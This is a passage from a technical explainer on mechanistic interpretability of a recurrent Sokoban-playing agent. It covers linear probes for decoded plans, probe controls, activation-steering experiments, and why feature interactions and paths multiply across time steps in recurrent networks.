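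In the 14-square levels that Bush and colleagues illustrate, the arrows decoded after the third tick lead the agent into the fatal push, which it does make if it has to act at once. With more ticks, a path grows back from the far end of the corridor, and the first push changes when the path reaches the entrance. Because the arrows show the route that the agent then walks, they contain more than a simple warning signal, which would also need more time to spread along a longer corridor.

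#### Pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues used the same kind of measurement to test whether the agent walks in circles to gain time for planning. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at the same point in episodes where the agent was not pacing. F1 then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 points outside them. The number of squares with arrows also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 per step instead of 1.37.

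The agent tends to pace when its plan is unfinished, which fits the hypothesis. The faster improvement is weaker evidence, because Taufeeque and colleagues matched the steps by time but not by plan quality, and a plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%. The figures also fit an agent that wanders because it hasn't yet settled on a route.

Another of their experiments makes it more likely that the agents wait on purpose. They trained new agents that could also stand still, and gave standing still a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more these agents stood still, while the total number of steps they spent on cycles, including the pauses, stayed about the same. An agent that was only undecided about its route would have less reason to stand still instead of moving.

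#### Emergence during training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes for each copy, because each one behaves differently and so needs its own labels. They counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each copy could solve with five thinking steps but not without them. This number was higher for copies with higher probe scores, and for copies whose decoded plans improved more between the first tick and the fifteenth.

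The two abilities developed together, as they should if the network uses the stored directions to plan. But many things improve during the first 50 million steps, and any two of them will be correlated. An agent may also behave erratically early in training, which makes its future hard to predict from any source, so part of the rise in the probe scores could reflect steadier behaviour. Separating these explanations would require comparing agents that are equally good at the game but differ in how clearly they represent future moves.

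### What a high score leaves open

Sokoban involves no chance, and the trained agent always takes the action it rates highest. All its future moves therefore follow from the board and the current contents of its memory, and a powerful enough probe could compute them from these. The result is significant because a weighted sum of 32 numbers is enough. Such a sum can't trace a route through a maze, so the network must have already done most of the computation.

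A probe could predict many future moves even if the network represented only facts about the board. Suppose that one channel is high wherever the nearest target lies to the right, and another is high wherever a box could pass freely. A probe could add the two and correctly predict many pushes to the right. On easy levels, where most boxes go directly to a nearby target, a few such facts might be enough for a good score. They would help less on the hard levels that Taufeeque and colleagues used, and they would not explain why the arrows in the corridor levels change only once the path has reached the entrance.

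#### An arrow for every square

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so the network might compute for every square what it would do if the agent or a box were there. Following these local directions from any square would lead to the goal, but they wouldn't record any particular route.

The "never" labels are evidence that the network stores more than an arrow for every square. When the 1×1 probe on layer 3 predicts that the agent will never step onto a square again, it is correct 98% of the time, compared with 83% for the baseline. If the network stored only the arrows, a probe couldn't tell the squares the agent will visit from those it won't, so the network must also represent which squares are on the route.

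Arrows on the right squares show where each box will go, but not which box the agent will push first. If the agent's path crosses itself, the crossing square has a label only for the next visit. Bush and colleagues looked for the order directly with probes that read an entire layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later. These probes, with 10,240 weights each, did only slightly better than the observation baseline. Taufeeque and colleagues had more success with a probe for the next box the agent would move, which reached an F1 of 74.2%. Their probe for the next target the agent would fill reached 54.3%. The network therefore seems to store routes more clearly than their order.

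This is not necessarily a problem for the definition of a causally represented plan, which concerns only the action the agent would take in a later game state that the observer supplies. An agent can also follow a map of arrows without a separate list of moves, because each move brings it to a new square with its own arrow. But if "plan" means an ordered sequence that the network holds all at once, the probes provide only part of one.

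#### The agent's moves or the puzzle's solution

Bush and colleagues' agent rarely fails an unfiltered level, so its future moves nearly always solve the puzzle. A probe that predicts them may be decoding facts about the solution instead of the agent's own intention. Mistakes help distinguish the two, because a mistaken move isn't part of a solution. In the corridor levels, the decoded arrows included the push that made the agent fail before the agent made it, which is some evidence that they represent its intention. A larger test could use two agents that solve the same levels by different routes. If the arrows decoded from one agent's network predicted both agents' moves equally well, they would represent the puzzle and not that network's plan.

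None of these comparisons shows that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Both groups tested this by editing the activations. A probe can combine channels that drive the agent's behaviour with channels that are only correlated with them, as the 2025 paper on path channels found in this network.

### Controls for probes

Researchers have several ways of checking where a probe's success comes from, and each excludes a different explanation.

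Restricting the probe rules out the possibility that it solved the puzzle by itself, but it could still be combining simpler facts about the board.

An observation baseline measures how much an equally simple probe can predict without the network. Comparing against it discounts labels that are obvious from the input, such as "never" for every wall. But even the 7×7 version, which can cover most of the 8×8 board, only adds up weighted inputs, so it can't follow a route around a wall. Almost any network that combines information from distant squares might beat it, whether or not the network plans.

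An untrained network can test whether a probe's accuracy comes from the architecture rather than from training. The researcher keeps the architecture but randomizes the weights, shows the network the same boards, and trains new probes to predict the trained agent's moves. Random convolutional layers also mix information from neighbouring squares, and a probe can sometimes use this mixture well. If the new probes score nearly as well as the original ones, the architecture explains the result. If they score much worse, training must have produced most of what the original probes read, though not necessarily as part of a plan.

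**Control tasks**, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed for probes of language models, replace the real labels with arbitrary ones. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. For Sokoban, one could assign a random direction to each 3×3 arrangement of walls and boxes. If a probe learned these labels as well as the real ones, it would be flexible enough to fit almost any labels, and its success on the real ones would mean little. A much higher score on the real labels rules out the probe's flexibility as the explanation, but doesn't show why the network contains the real information.

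Bush and colleagues used restricted probes and observation baselines, but not untrained networks or control tasks. The missing control tasks matter little here, since 160 weights can't memorise much from almost seven million labelled squares. Testing an untrained network would be more useful, because it would show how much of the difference between 0.52 and about 0.94 comes from training. The copies of the network from early in training are a partial substitute, but each copy's labels were based on its own behaviour, so their scores don't show how well a skilled network's moves can be predicted from an unskilled one.

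### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Bush and colleagues found that their network clearly represents future moves when they probed by square instead of by time step. If they had tested only whether it represents "the action in five steps", they might have concluded that it stores hardly anything about its future. They say that the action probes falsified the hypothesis that the agent plans with an ordered list of actions. Strictly, the probes showed only that a linear probe can't read such a list.

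The network might also encode the right concept in a form the probe can't read. A linear probe would fail, for example, if two channels meant "left" when their signs matched and "right" when their signs differed. A non-linear probe could read this code, but it could also compute more of the answer itself. Bush and colleagues note that they assumed linear coding and a match between activations and squares. The second assumption suits convolutional networks but would probably fail for a simulated robot controlled by a fully connected network, whose activations have no spatial positions.

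Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was pacing. Its F1 was 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes, and they suggest that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle. That may be correct, but the network could instead represent that its plan is not ready, which would make it pace without separately recording that it is pacing.

A plan may also be more abstract than the concepts researchers think to probe for. A chess player may intend to attack on the kingside without particular moves in mind, and a Sokoban player may decide to clear a corridor before working out how. A probe for individual moves would miss these plans until the player had chosen specific moves.

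### Decoding without choosing concepts first

Some methods avoid this problem because researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance. Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on their network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct each set of activations from a few features in a much larger collection. Researchers then inspect the features and try to work out what they represent. The team found features for targets, for boxes on and off targets, and for the agent's next move. The autoencoders added little in this network, because its own channels already represented all of these about as well or better. The channels for the next move scored an average of 5.9 F1 points higher than the corresponding features. The method also still relies on human judgement, since people can recognise only features that match concepts they already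 have.

A more ambitious approach is to recover whole future positions from the network's activations. If a network represents future positions internally, it might encode them in the same format as the input position. A decoder that can reconstruct the board from the encoded input might then also reconstruct those future positions from intermediate activations.

One group of researchers first tried this on the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. They trained a recurrent network to predict how many cells would be alive after a few steps, and trained a decoder to reconstruct only the starting grid. They also trained the decoder to produce realistic grids, because otherwise the decoded cells tended to fall between alive and dead. When they applied the decoder to the network's later activations, the decoded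 grids resembled the true later states of the game, with an average correlation between 0.73 and 0.93 depending on the number of steps in the game and in the network.

This network had no choices to make, so it was simulating the game rather than planning. The researchers had also trained it to count the living cells in the starting grid with the same component that counted them at the end, which encouraged it to use one format throughout. Training may not favor a single format in a network that learns to play a game by itself.

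The researchers then tried the decoder on an existing AlphaZero-style chess network, which they left unchanged. Decoding the intermediate layers mostly produced the current position with pieces added or missing, apparently at random. Some layers produced legal queen moves, but not consistently. Training the decoder to produce realistic positions made no noticeable difference.

The researchers leave open the possibility that the chess network does search and the method missed it. They think networks probably plan with more abstract representations than those used for the input. A network may be able to choose a move without representing where every piece will stand. They therefore doubt that the method, in its present form, can detect planning in more realistic networks. The same doubt would apply to the Sokoban agent, whose decoded plans consist of arrows on squares rather than pictures of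 future boards.

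## Changing the decoded plan and watching the agent

A DRC chooses an action and also estimates the remaining reward, which depends largely on how many steps are left. A record of the agent's route would help with this estimate even if it didn't affect the choice of action. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe on the average of each channel over the board, and it accounted for 95.2% to 99.5% of the variation in the network's reward estimate, depending on the layer. They think the probe is indirectly counting the squares on the agent's route. A network could therefore choose its moves without planning, predict the route that those moves will produce, and use the prediction only to estimate its reward. Its future moves might be as easy to decode as a planner's.

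To find out whether the stored route affects the agent's moves, experimenters edit the route and watch what the agent does.

### Decodable but unused

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between what a probe can decode and what an agent does. In one task, three language models acting as agents each had to cross a 5×5 grid, seeing only the four neighbouring cells at each step but keeping their earlier observations. The researchers trained linear probes to predict how good each move was, measured by the shortest remaining path on the part of the map the model had seen. In 34.2% to 58.3% of positions, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The model chose the best move when the probe did not in at most 1.8% of positions.

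This doesn't quite show that the models had computed the best move but didn't use it. The probe combines thousands of activations, so it may do some of the calculation itself. However, the probe ranked moves correctly where the agent had to take a detour, which a baseline using straight-line grid distance could not.

The Sokoban probes could not have revealed that a network stores a route without using it. Their labels are the agent's own later moves, so any disagreement between the decoded plan and the behaviour counts as a probe error. Detecting an unused route requires editing it and watching whether the agent's behaviour changes.

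### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To make the network represent a square as having label k, Bush and colleagues add the probe's own weights for that label to one layer's memory at the square:

g′ = g + w_k

As in the formula for the probe's score, g stands for the activations and w_k for the weights. The edit raises the score for label k by w_k · w_k, whatever the score was before.

They tested this on two sets of 200 levels, each made by rotating and reflecting 25 handmade levels to get eight versions of each. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short path or a long one. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent chooses the short option.

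At every step of the episode, the researchers add the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also add an arrow at the start of the long route at each step until the agent or the box has made that first move. The edit succeeds only if the agent then solves the level by the long route. For comparison, they use vectors from probes with random weights, scaled to a similar length.

| Layer edited | Agent route, trained probes | Agent route, random probes | Box route, trained probes | Box route, random probes |
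|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

Each figure is an average over five probes, with the standard deviation in brackets. For the trained probes, the standard deviation was at most 2.4 points.

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, but their success rate varied widely. Given an average of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, at least one of the five random probes for layer 3 must have sent the agent down the long path in more than two-thirds of the levels. The design of the levels may explain this. There are only two routes, and the edit disturbs every square of one of them at every step, so almost any disturbance that turns the agent away from the short route will look like successful steering. The trained vectors still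 did much better on average. The clearest result was for box routes in layer 3, where the random vectors almost never worked, and the weakest was for box routes in layer 1.

Bush and colleagues also left out the "never" vectors, leaving only the arrows. The success rate fell, much more for agent routes than for box routes. They infer that the network plans the agent's walking mainly by avoiding certain squares, and relies less on avoidance when it plans box routes. The drop also means that the high scores for agent routes come partly from closing one path, not just from directing the agent along the other.

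In the illustrated examples, the probe decodes a path along the long route after four steps, including on unedited squares. A network that extends the added arrow into a full plan would produce this result. But the agent took those four steps with the short route still marked "never", so it may have made a new plan from its new position. Decoding the plan before the agent's first move would help separate these explanations.

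### The smallest sufficient edit

Adding a fixed vector takes no account of what the activations already contain. Taufeeque and colleagues instead make the smallest change that raises the label's score to a chosen level α. If h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights for the label, the edited activations are

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p),

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of the weights. Suppose there are only two activations, with h = (1, 0), p = (3, 4) and α = 30.

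1. The present score is h · p = 3, which is 27 short of α.
2. Since ‖p‖² = 9 + 16 = 25, the edit adds 27/25 = 1.08 times p, or (3.24, 4.32).
3. The result is h′ = (4.24, 4.32), and its score is 3 × 4.24 + 4 × 4.32 = 30.

Adding p instead would give (4, 4), with a score of 28. The two methods nearly agree here because the first method also had to raise the score by about 25. If the score had already been 30, the first method would have changed nothing, while adding p would have raised it to 55. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other labels to zero, so that the old direction no longer competes with the new one.

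They tested their edits on hard Boxoban levels and measured how often the agent's action changed in the intended way. They chose α separately for each probe by trying a range of values.

| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

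A probe that predicts well doesn't necessarily have a large effect when used to intervene on the agent. The next-box probe predicts slightly better than the agent-direction probe, but intervening with it changes the agent's behavior even less. The decoded routes leave out the order of the boxes, and there is therefore little evidence that the agent acts on the information this probe decodes about that order.

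#### What "best case" selects for

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that box-direction edits seemed to work only when the new push would not cause a "naive deadlock". For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if the box later had to leave that wall to reach its target. They therefore added a best-case measure alongside the average. The average counts each edit separately, while the best case tries all three alternative directions and counts a success if any of them works without causing a naive deadlock. This is presumably why the average uses 24,000 data points and the best case 8,000.

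This adjustment is reasonable because an agent that refuses a disastrous push may still be using its plan. But three attempts are also more likely to produce a success than one. If each attempt independently had a 49.3% chance, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.507³ = 87% of the time, more than the observed 82.5%. The same calculation for agent directions gives 19.8%, close to the observed 20.7%. The rise from the average to the best case is therefore not by itself evidence that the network was avoiding deadlocks.

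The best case shows how often a probe gives the experimenter any control over the agent. The average comes closer to measuring whether the agent does what the edited plan indicates, which the definition of a causally represented plan requires. On hard levels, the agent on average follows the edited plan about half the time when box directions are edited, but rarely when agent directions are.

### Why the agent-direction results differ

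Bush and colleagues used probes to redirect the agent in more than 90% of their levels. Taufeeque and colleagues used probes for nearly the same property but redirected the agent in only 7.1% of their trials.

The difference is partly due to the levels used. In a simple level with two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues could also control which path the agent took by editing its directions on the first step alone. This effect was weaker in levels with more workable paths, where editing the box directions guided the agent better. They conclude that box directions take priority over the agent's own directions.

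The agent's planned path also matters less while it is pushing a box, because the box's route then determines where the agent goes. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) use this to explain why editing the agent-movement channels had a modest effect, since their test included steps on which the agent was pushing. The same explanation probably applies to the probes. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, by contrast, the agent has to choose its path before it reaches any box.

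Bush and colleagues' edits also covered more of the board and lasted longer. They blocked the short path and kept it blocked, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the agent, box or target was at the time. The formula is a less likely cause of the low score, because Taufeeque and colleagues report that they needed their more precise edit to see any causal effects on hard levels.

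The two groups also measured success differently. One checked whether the agent solved the whole level by the chosen route, and the other checked whether an edit changed the agent's action as intended. Solving the level is the harder requirement, but an edit that continues for many steps has many chances to redirect the agent. The labels for their agent-direction probes also differ slightly, since one probe predicts how the agent will arrive at a square and the other predicts how it will leave.

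Neither study varied these factors one at a time across both networks. Testing both kinds of edit on the same network and the same levels would show how much each factor contributes. For now, the results suggest that the agent's decoded path influences where it walks when it has a free choice, but only weakly in ordinary difficult play.

### Changing an action or changing a plan

An experimenter can steer an agent without editing a plan. In the Sokoban network, some channels represent only the next action, and Taufeeque and colleagues could change the agent's move 98.9% to 99.7% of the time by editing them, more reliably than with any of their edits to the stored routes. A policy that acts purely by habit must also represent its next action before taking it, so editing that representation could work just as well.

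This limits what the 49.3% for box directions can show. The edit changed the arrow on the square where the box stood, and the experiment measured whether the agent acted accordingly. The network evidently uses that arrow, but this result doesn't show whether it also uses the arrows further along the route, as it would have to if it were planning.

Suppose the agent has the small position below, where it normally pushes the box up and then right onto the target.

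```
start       after the push up
######      ######
#   .#      #  $.#
# @$ #      #  @ #
#   ##      #   ##
######      ######
```

Before the agent moves, an experimenter changes only the arrow on the square above the box, from "right" to "left". If the agent carries out its stored route, it will push the box up as usual, then walk round to the other side and push it left, away from the target. An agent that works out each push only when it gets there will push the box right, as it normally does, but so will an agent that stores a route and corrects the false arrow before using it. Pushing the box left would therefore be strong evidence that the agent follows a stored plan, while pushing it right would be hard to interpret.

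Bush and colleagues came closer to testing the influence of later moves with what they call Cutoff levels. These are similar to the corridor levels in which the agent needs time to avoid an obvious push that would block the entrance. The agent solves none of the 200 Cutoff levels when it must act at once, but solves the vast majority after a few thinking steps. In one experiment, the researchers edited only the target square in the entrance, adding the arrow for the agent's later step into the corridor. When they did this in layer 2, the agent usually solved the level, which it can do only by first pushing the box out of the way.

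Information about a later step changed an earlier push, which is the best evidence in either study that the network uses more of its plan than the next move. An edit to layer 2 that instead marked the direction the box should move did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, however, this edit worked better than the one for the agent's step. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its planned moves in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3, and updates the box routes in layer 3.

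In these levels, however, the edited target is right next to the box, so the network may have learned a rule against pushing a box onto a neighbouring square that the agent will need. Such a rule would still use information about the future, but only a few moves ahead. Edits deeper in the corridor would show whether more distant parts of the plan can also change the first push.

### Misleading successes and failures

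An edit can change the agent's behaviour just by producing activations that never occur in normal play. Both groups found that overly strong edits worked less well, and Taufeeque and colleagues saw them cause random actions. Bush and colleagues also found that editing more squares along the long route made weak edits work better but strong edits work worse. They think the stronger combinations move the network too far from its usual states.

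Adding a random vector of the same length tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Luo and colleagues used this control and also looked for a more natural edit than the probe's direction. They compared pairs of grid observations that differed in whether one cell was blocked or free, and recorded how the value of each move and the model's activations changed. From many such pairs, they fitted a linear map from a change in value to the change in activations that normally comes with it. To encourage a move, they added the activation change that this map predicted for it.

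These edits shifted the models towards the better move more consistently than edits along the probe's direction, especially in later layers. Neither random vectors of the same size nor a map fitted to shuffled pairs had the same consistent effect. The researchers then used the probe to choose a move and the fitted map to push the model towards it. On 100 unseen grids, this raised the smallest model's success rate from 14% to 30%.

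The earlier example with two activations shows why a probe's direction can be good for reading a property but poor for changing it. Suppose the network uses only the first activation, and the second merely tends to rise with it. A probe may give weight to both because both help it predict. The edit adds only 3.24 to the activation the network uses and 4.32 to the one it ignores, yet the probe still outputs the full score of 30. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower causal scores of the Sokoban probes to a mixture of this kind. A more natural edit could copy how activations change when a new wall forces a box onto another route.

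#### When the agent returns to its own plan

In one nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the box's direction for the first four steps, and the agent followed the edits. When they stopped, it worked out a shorter route instead of continuing the one they had started. They report that in most cases the agent makes a better plan once they stop imposing a poor one.

This could mean that the network compares the two routes and chooses the better one. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest another explanation, that they edited only one square and the rest of the board still contained information that contradicted the edit. The network might also rebuild its plan from the board at every step, in which case any edit would fade whether the new route was good or bad. Bush and colleagues' main experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because their edits kept blocking the short route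 throughout the episode.

#### When an edit does nothing

An edit may also fail because the network stores the same information more than once. The probes decoded future moves from all three layers, so the network might restore an edited layer from the other two, or from the picture of the board, which enters every layer again at each tick. The small effect of agent-direction edits therefore doesn't prove that the network doesn't use its planned path. Editing every layer at once would be a better test, but it would be more likely to produce states the network never normally enters.

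### Testing whether the network evaluates plans

The edits show that stored moves influence the agent's actions, but not that the network predicts a plan's consequences and keeps or rejects the plan on that basis. The agent's apparent refusal to follow edits into deadlocks may be evidence of such evaluation, but a simple habit of not pushing boxes against walls could explain many of these cases.

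A more direct test would edit the agent's activations during the earlier behavioural test, which uses pairs of levels that differ in a single wall. In both levels, a box has a usual route to its target and an alternative of the same length that begins with a different push. The alternative works in the first level, but in the second the extra wall blocks it far from the box. The experimenter would write the complete alternative route into all three layers, using activations recorded in the first level on a run where the agent took that route. The experimenter would then stop editing and give the agent several thinking steps, using a probe to decode its plan after every tick.

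The possible explanations predict different results:

- If the network only follows stored arrows, the alternative should remain in both levels.
- If it rebuilds its usual plan from the board regardless of what is stored, the alternative should disappear from both at about the same rate.
- If it evaluates the route, the alternative should remain where it works and disappear where it doesn't. The change should begin near the extra wall and spread back towards the box, and it should take longer to reach the box when the wall is further away.

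The experimenter would then let the agent move. If the surviving plan controls its actions, the agent should begin with the alternative push in the first level and the usual push in the second.

Another edit could test whether the network's information about the blocked square causes it to reject the route. The experimenter would replace the activations around the extra wall with those from the level without it, repeating this at every tick because the input image keeps showing the wall. If the agent kept the impossible route and tried to follow it, the rejection must have depended on what the network represented at the far end of the route. If it still abandoned the route, something else would be the cause, perhaps a general preference for its usual plan.

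To test for search in the strict sense, the experimenter would have to store two workable routes at once and see whether the network keeps the one that earns more reward. Shorter routes usually earn more, but a network that builds its plans square by square would also finish them sooner, and might keep whichever route it completes first. The experimenter could separate these explanations by storing most of the longer route in advance, which gives it a head start. A network that chooses by value should still switch to the shorter route.

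## Why feature interactions multiply over time steps

Editing a network's activations can show that a wall far along a route makes the agent abandon the route, but not how the information travelled from the wall to the box. In a DRC, it would have travelled over many ticks, and at each tick it could have moved through any of the channels in each layer. A full explanation has to identify the channels that carried it, and the number of possible paths grows very quickly with the number of ticks.

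To count feature interactions, researchers unroll the network. A recurrent network applies the same layers at every time step, and unrolling means drawing a separate copy of those layers for each one. Influence then runs only forwards, from each copy to the next, as in an ordinary deep network with one layer per step.

### Four counts

Suppose an unrolled network has n features at each of T steps, and any feature can affect any feature at the next step. In a Sokoban network, three of the features might represent a wall, a planned route and a push to the right.

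The smallest count includes only links, meaning effects of a feature at one step on a feature at the next. There are n² links between each pair of neighbouring steps. A larger count also includes effects across longer gaps, such as the effect of the wall at step 1 on the push at step 4. This count has n² effects for each of the T(T−1)/2 pairs of steps.

A path also specifies the feature at every step in between. The wall feature might affect the route feature at step 2, which might then persist through step 3 and affect the push at step 4. Or the wall feature might itself persist through step 3 and affect the push directly. With three features, nine different paths connect the wall at step 1 to the push at step 4. If the push comes at step 8, there are 729 paths.

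Features have a joint interaction when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, the wall may matter only if the route runs through its square. Any two or more of the nT feature values could interact, so there are 2^(nT) − nT − 1 possible interactions, one for each subset except the empty one and the nT subsets with one member.

| What is counted | Formula | n = 3, T = 4 | n = 3, T = 8 |
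|---|---|---|---|
| Links between adjacent steps | n²(T−1) | 27 | 63 |
| Pairs across any two steps | n²T(T−1)/2 | 54 | 252 |
| Paths from the first step to the last | n^T | 81 | 6,561 |
| Joint interactions | 2^(nT) − nT − 1 | 4,083 | 16,777,191 |

Each additional time step adds nine links, triples the number of paths, and multiplies the number of joint interactions by about eight. A person could inspect 63 links one by one, but not 16 million joint interactions.

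### The counts in a DRC

A DRC(3,3) runs nine layer updates before each action, and each layer has 32 channels. Choosing one channel per update gives 32^9, or about 3.5×10^13, possible sequences for a single action. Two actions take 18 updates, which gives about 1.2×10^27 sequences.

Influence can also skip some updates, because each layer reads its own output from the previous tick as well as the layer below. If each layer counts as a single node, 13 routes lead from the first update to the ninth. Twelve of them pass through fewer than nine updates, and together they add only about 0.6% to the number of channel sequences. The gates add far more, because an earlier activation can affect the next output through any of the four gates, which multiplies the count by up to 4^9, or 262,144.

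These figures depend on how finely one divides the network. *Stabilizing RNN Gradients through Pre-training*, a 2023 paper on training recurrent networks, treats each layer as one node in a grid of layers and time steps. It proves that the number of routes grows more slowly than exponentially if only the number of steps or only the number of layers increases, but exponentially if both increase together. In a two-layer network, routes from the first layer to the second differ only in the step at which they move up, so their number grows in proportion to the number of steps. The proof doesn't cover the DRC, whose third layer feeds back into its first. In the DRC, the number of routes rises from 13 for one action to 406 for two.

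The number of paths grows much faster when gates are counted separately. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, studied how a two-layer LSTM makes a verb agree with its subject. They counted the paths from the subject to the verb, treating each gate as one node. There were 16 paths when the verb came straight after the subject, 6,946 when a phrase such as "behind the tree" came between them, and 41,561 in longer sentences that also had an adverb. Each layer had 650 units, so counting paths through individual units would have given a far larger number.

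### Gates multiply activations

Feature interactions grow with the number of paths, and also because gates multiply activations together, which makes one feature's effect depend on the values of others. If a network only added up weighted activations, each feature would have the same effect regardless of the others.

Suppose a network has three features, a, b and c, and replaces them at each step with the products ab, bc and ca. The first feature then develops like this:

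1. After one step it is ab.
2. After two steps it is ab × bc = ab²c.
3. After three steps it is ab²c × abc² = a²b³c³.

The degree, which is the sum of the exponents, goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. By the second step, the effect of changing *a* depends on both *b* and *c*. An update that is bilinear in the state, meaning it multiplies pairs of the state's activations, can double the degree each time, so nine updates could produce a polynomial of degree 512.

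A DRC can in principle go further. Because its old memory matters little, Taufeeque and colleagues approximate its output as

h ≈ o ⊙ tanh(μ + i ⊙ j),

where μ is an average value for what remains of the old memory. The network computes o, i and j from earlier outputs. Without the functions that squash these values into a fixed range, h would contain a product of three weighted sums, and its degree could triple at each update. Nine updates would give a degree of up to 3^9, or 19,683.

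The real network is not a polynomial, so this number indicates only how complicated the dependence could become. In practice, squashing often limits the interaction, because when a gate is close to 0 or 1, small changes in the features that control it have almost no effect.

*On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel et al., 2026) gives a related result for networks whose only non-linearity is multiplying activations. Each layer multiplies its previous state by the input from the layer below. The paper proves that adding a layer always lets such a network compute functions it could not compute before. Adding units to the existing layers doesn't raise the maximum degree of the polynomials it can compute.

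Lizaire and colleagues say that the maximum degree grows exponentially with depth, but their proof relies on a smaller increase. At the second time step, a network with L layers has degree at most L in the first input. The degree doesn't double at every step because one of the two factors comes from the layer below rather than from the layer's own state. Adding up the degrees over eight steps gives a maximum of 8 for one layer, 36 for two and 120 for three. The possible doubling or tripling in a DRC therefore comes from the form of its equations, not from their theorem.

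### How far influence spreads across the board

In a convolutional network, a path of influence between features can vary in which square it passes through at each update, as well as which channel. With 3×3 convolutions, a square can affect a 3×3 region after one update, a 5×5 region after two and a region 2k+1 squares wide after k. After nine updates the region is 19 squares wide, so one corner of a 10×10 board can affect the opposite corner within a single action.

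The DRC also has faster ways to spread information. Its encoder applies two 4×4 convolutions before the recurrent layers. Combined with the first 3×3 convolution, these let each gate receive input from a 9×9 area of the observation. Pool-and-inject then carries information to the whole board at the next tick. A researcher therefore can't rule out a distant wall as the cause of a change just because few updates have passed.

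The region that influence can reach grows quadratically with the number of updates, but the number of routes within it grows exponentially. Each update can move influence to any of eight neighbouring squares or leave it in place, so nine updates give 9^9, or about 387 million, routes from one square, ignoring the edges of the board. About 9.9 million of these lead from a square in the middle of the board back to itself. Only one leads from a corner to the opposite corner, because influence must move diagonally at every update. Combining the choices of channel and square gives up to 1.4×10^22 paths for each starting square, before counting gates.

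Many paths can produce a large effect even if each is unremarkable. *pLSTM* (2025) describes a recurrent network for data such as images, in which influence crosses a grid in two directions. The number of routes between two squares is

(Δx + Δy)! / (Δx! Δy!),

where Δx and Δy are the distances along each side. Between opposite corners of a 10×10 grid there are 48,620 routes. If every gate along the way is fully open, the contributions of all these routes add up, and the network's state can grow exponentially with distance. But if every gate passes on half of what it receives, each route passes on only 1/262,144 of the original value after 18 moves. All 48,620 together then pass on less than a fifth.

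### Why the counts overstate the difficulty

Earlier steps can affect later ones only through the complete state at each step in between. A wall detected at step 1 can influence a push at step 8 only by changing the state at steps 2 to 7. In the example with three features and eight steps, 189 of the 252 pairs are between non-adjacent steps, and all their effects pass through the 63 links between neighbouring steps. The complete recurrent state of a DRC on a 10×10 board contains 19,200 numbers (two for each channel and square in each of three layers). That is a lot to inspect, but it does not grow with the length of the episode.

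A simple mechanism can also produce a complicated joint interaction. Lizaire and colleagues tested networks on parity, the task of determining whether a sequence of 1s and −1s contains an even number of −1s. The answer depends on all the inputs together, so knowing 19 of 20 inputs isn't enough to determine it. Yet a network can solve the task by storing one number and multiplying it by each new input. Lizaire and colleagues' multiplying networks needed only five units to track five sequences at once. A researcher who found the update rule would need to understand only a single multiplication, instead of testing about a million subsets of the 20 inputs.

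The second researcher benefits because a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC has 24,576 kernels that connect one recurrent channel to another (32×32 for each combination of three layers, four gates and two sources). The network uses them at every square and tick, so understanding one kernel explains part of the computation throughout an episode of up to about 360 ticks. The team found such reused kernels, including some that extend a planned route by one square. However, a kernel's effect depends on the gate values, which change from tick to tick.

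Some network designs also limit how features interact within each update. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) explains that in a bilinear layer, the joint effect of many features is a sum of pairwise effects. With 32 features, each output needs at most 528 distinct products, compared with more than four billion subsets of features. In a fully non-linear layer, each feature's contribution can depend on all the others in a way that no such sum captures. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) turns the weights of bilinear layers into tables of these pairwise effects, without changing what the layers compute.

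In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained game-playing agents with bilinear convolutional layers and found that they performed about as well as ordinary ones. Such agents would be easier to study one layer at a time. But stacking bilinear layers still raises the polynomial degree, so the effects of a whole sequence of updates would not reduce to interactions between pairs of features.

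Local convolutions reduce the number of connections between squares. If every square on a 10×10 board could directly affect every square, including itself, there would be 10,000 connections for each pair of channels. A 3×3 convolution has 784, after accounting for the board's edges. Pool-and-inject also connects squares across the whole board, but it passes on limited information because it summarises each channel in just two numbers.

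#### Adding up paths without listing them

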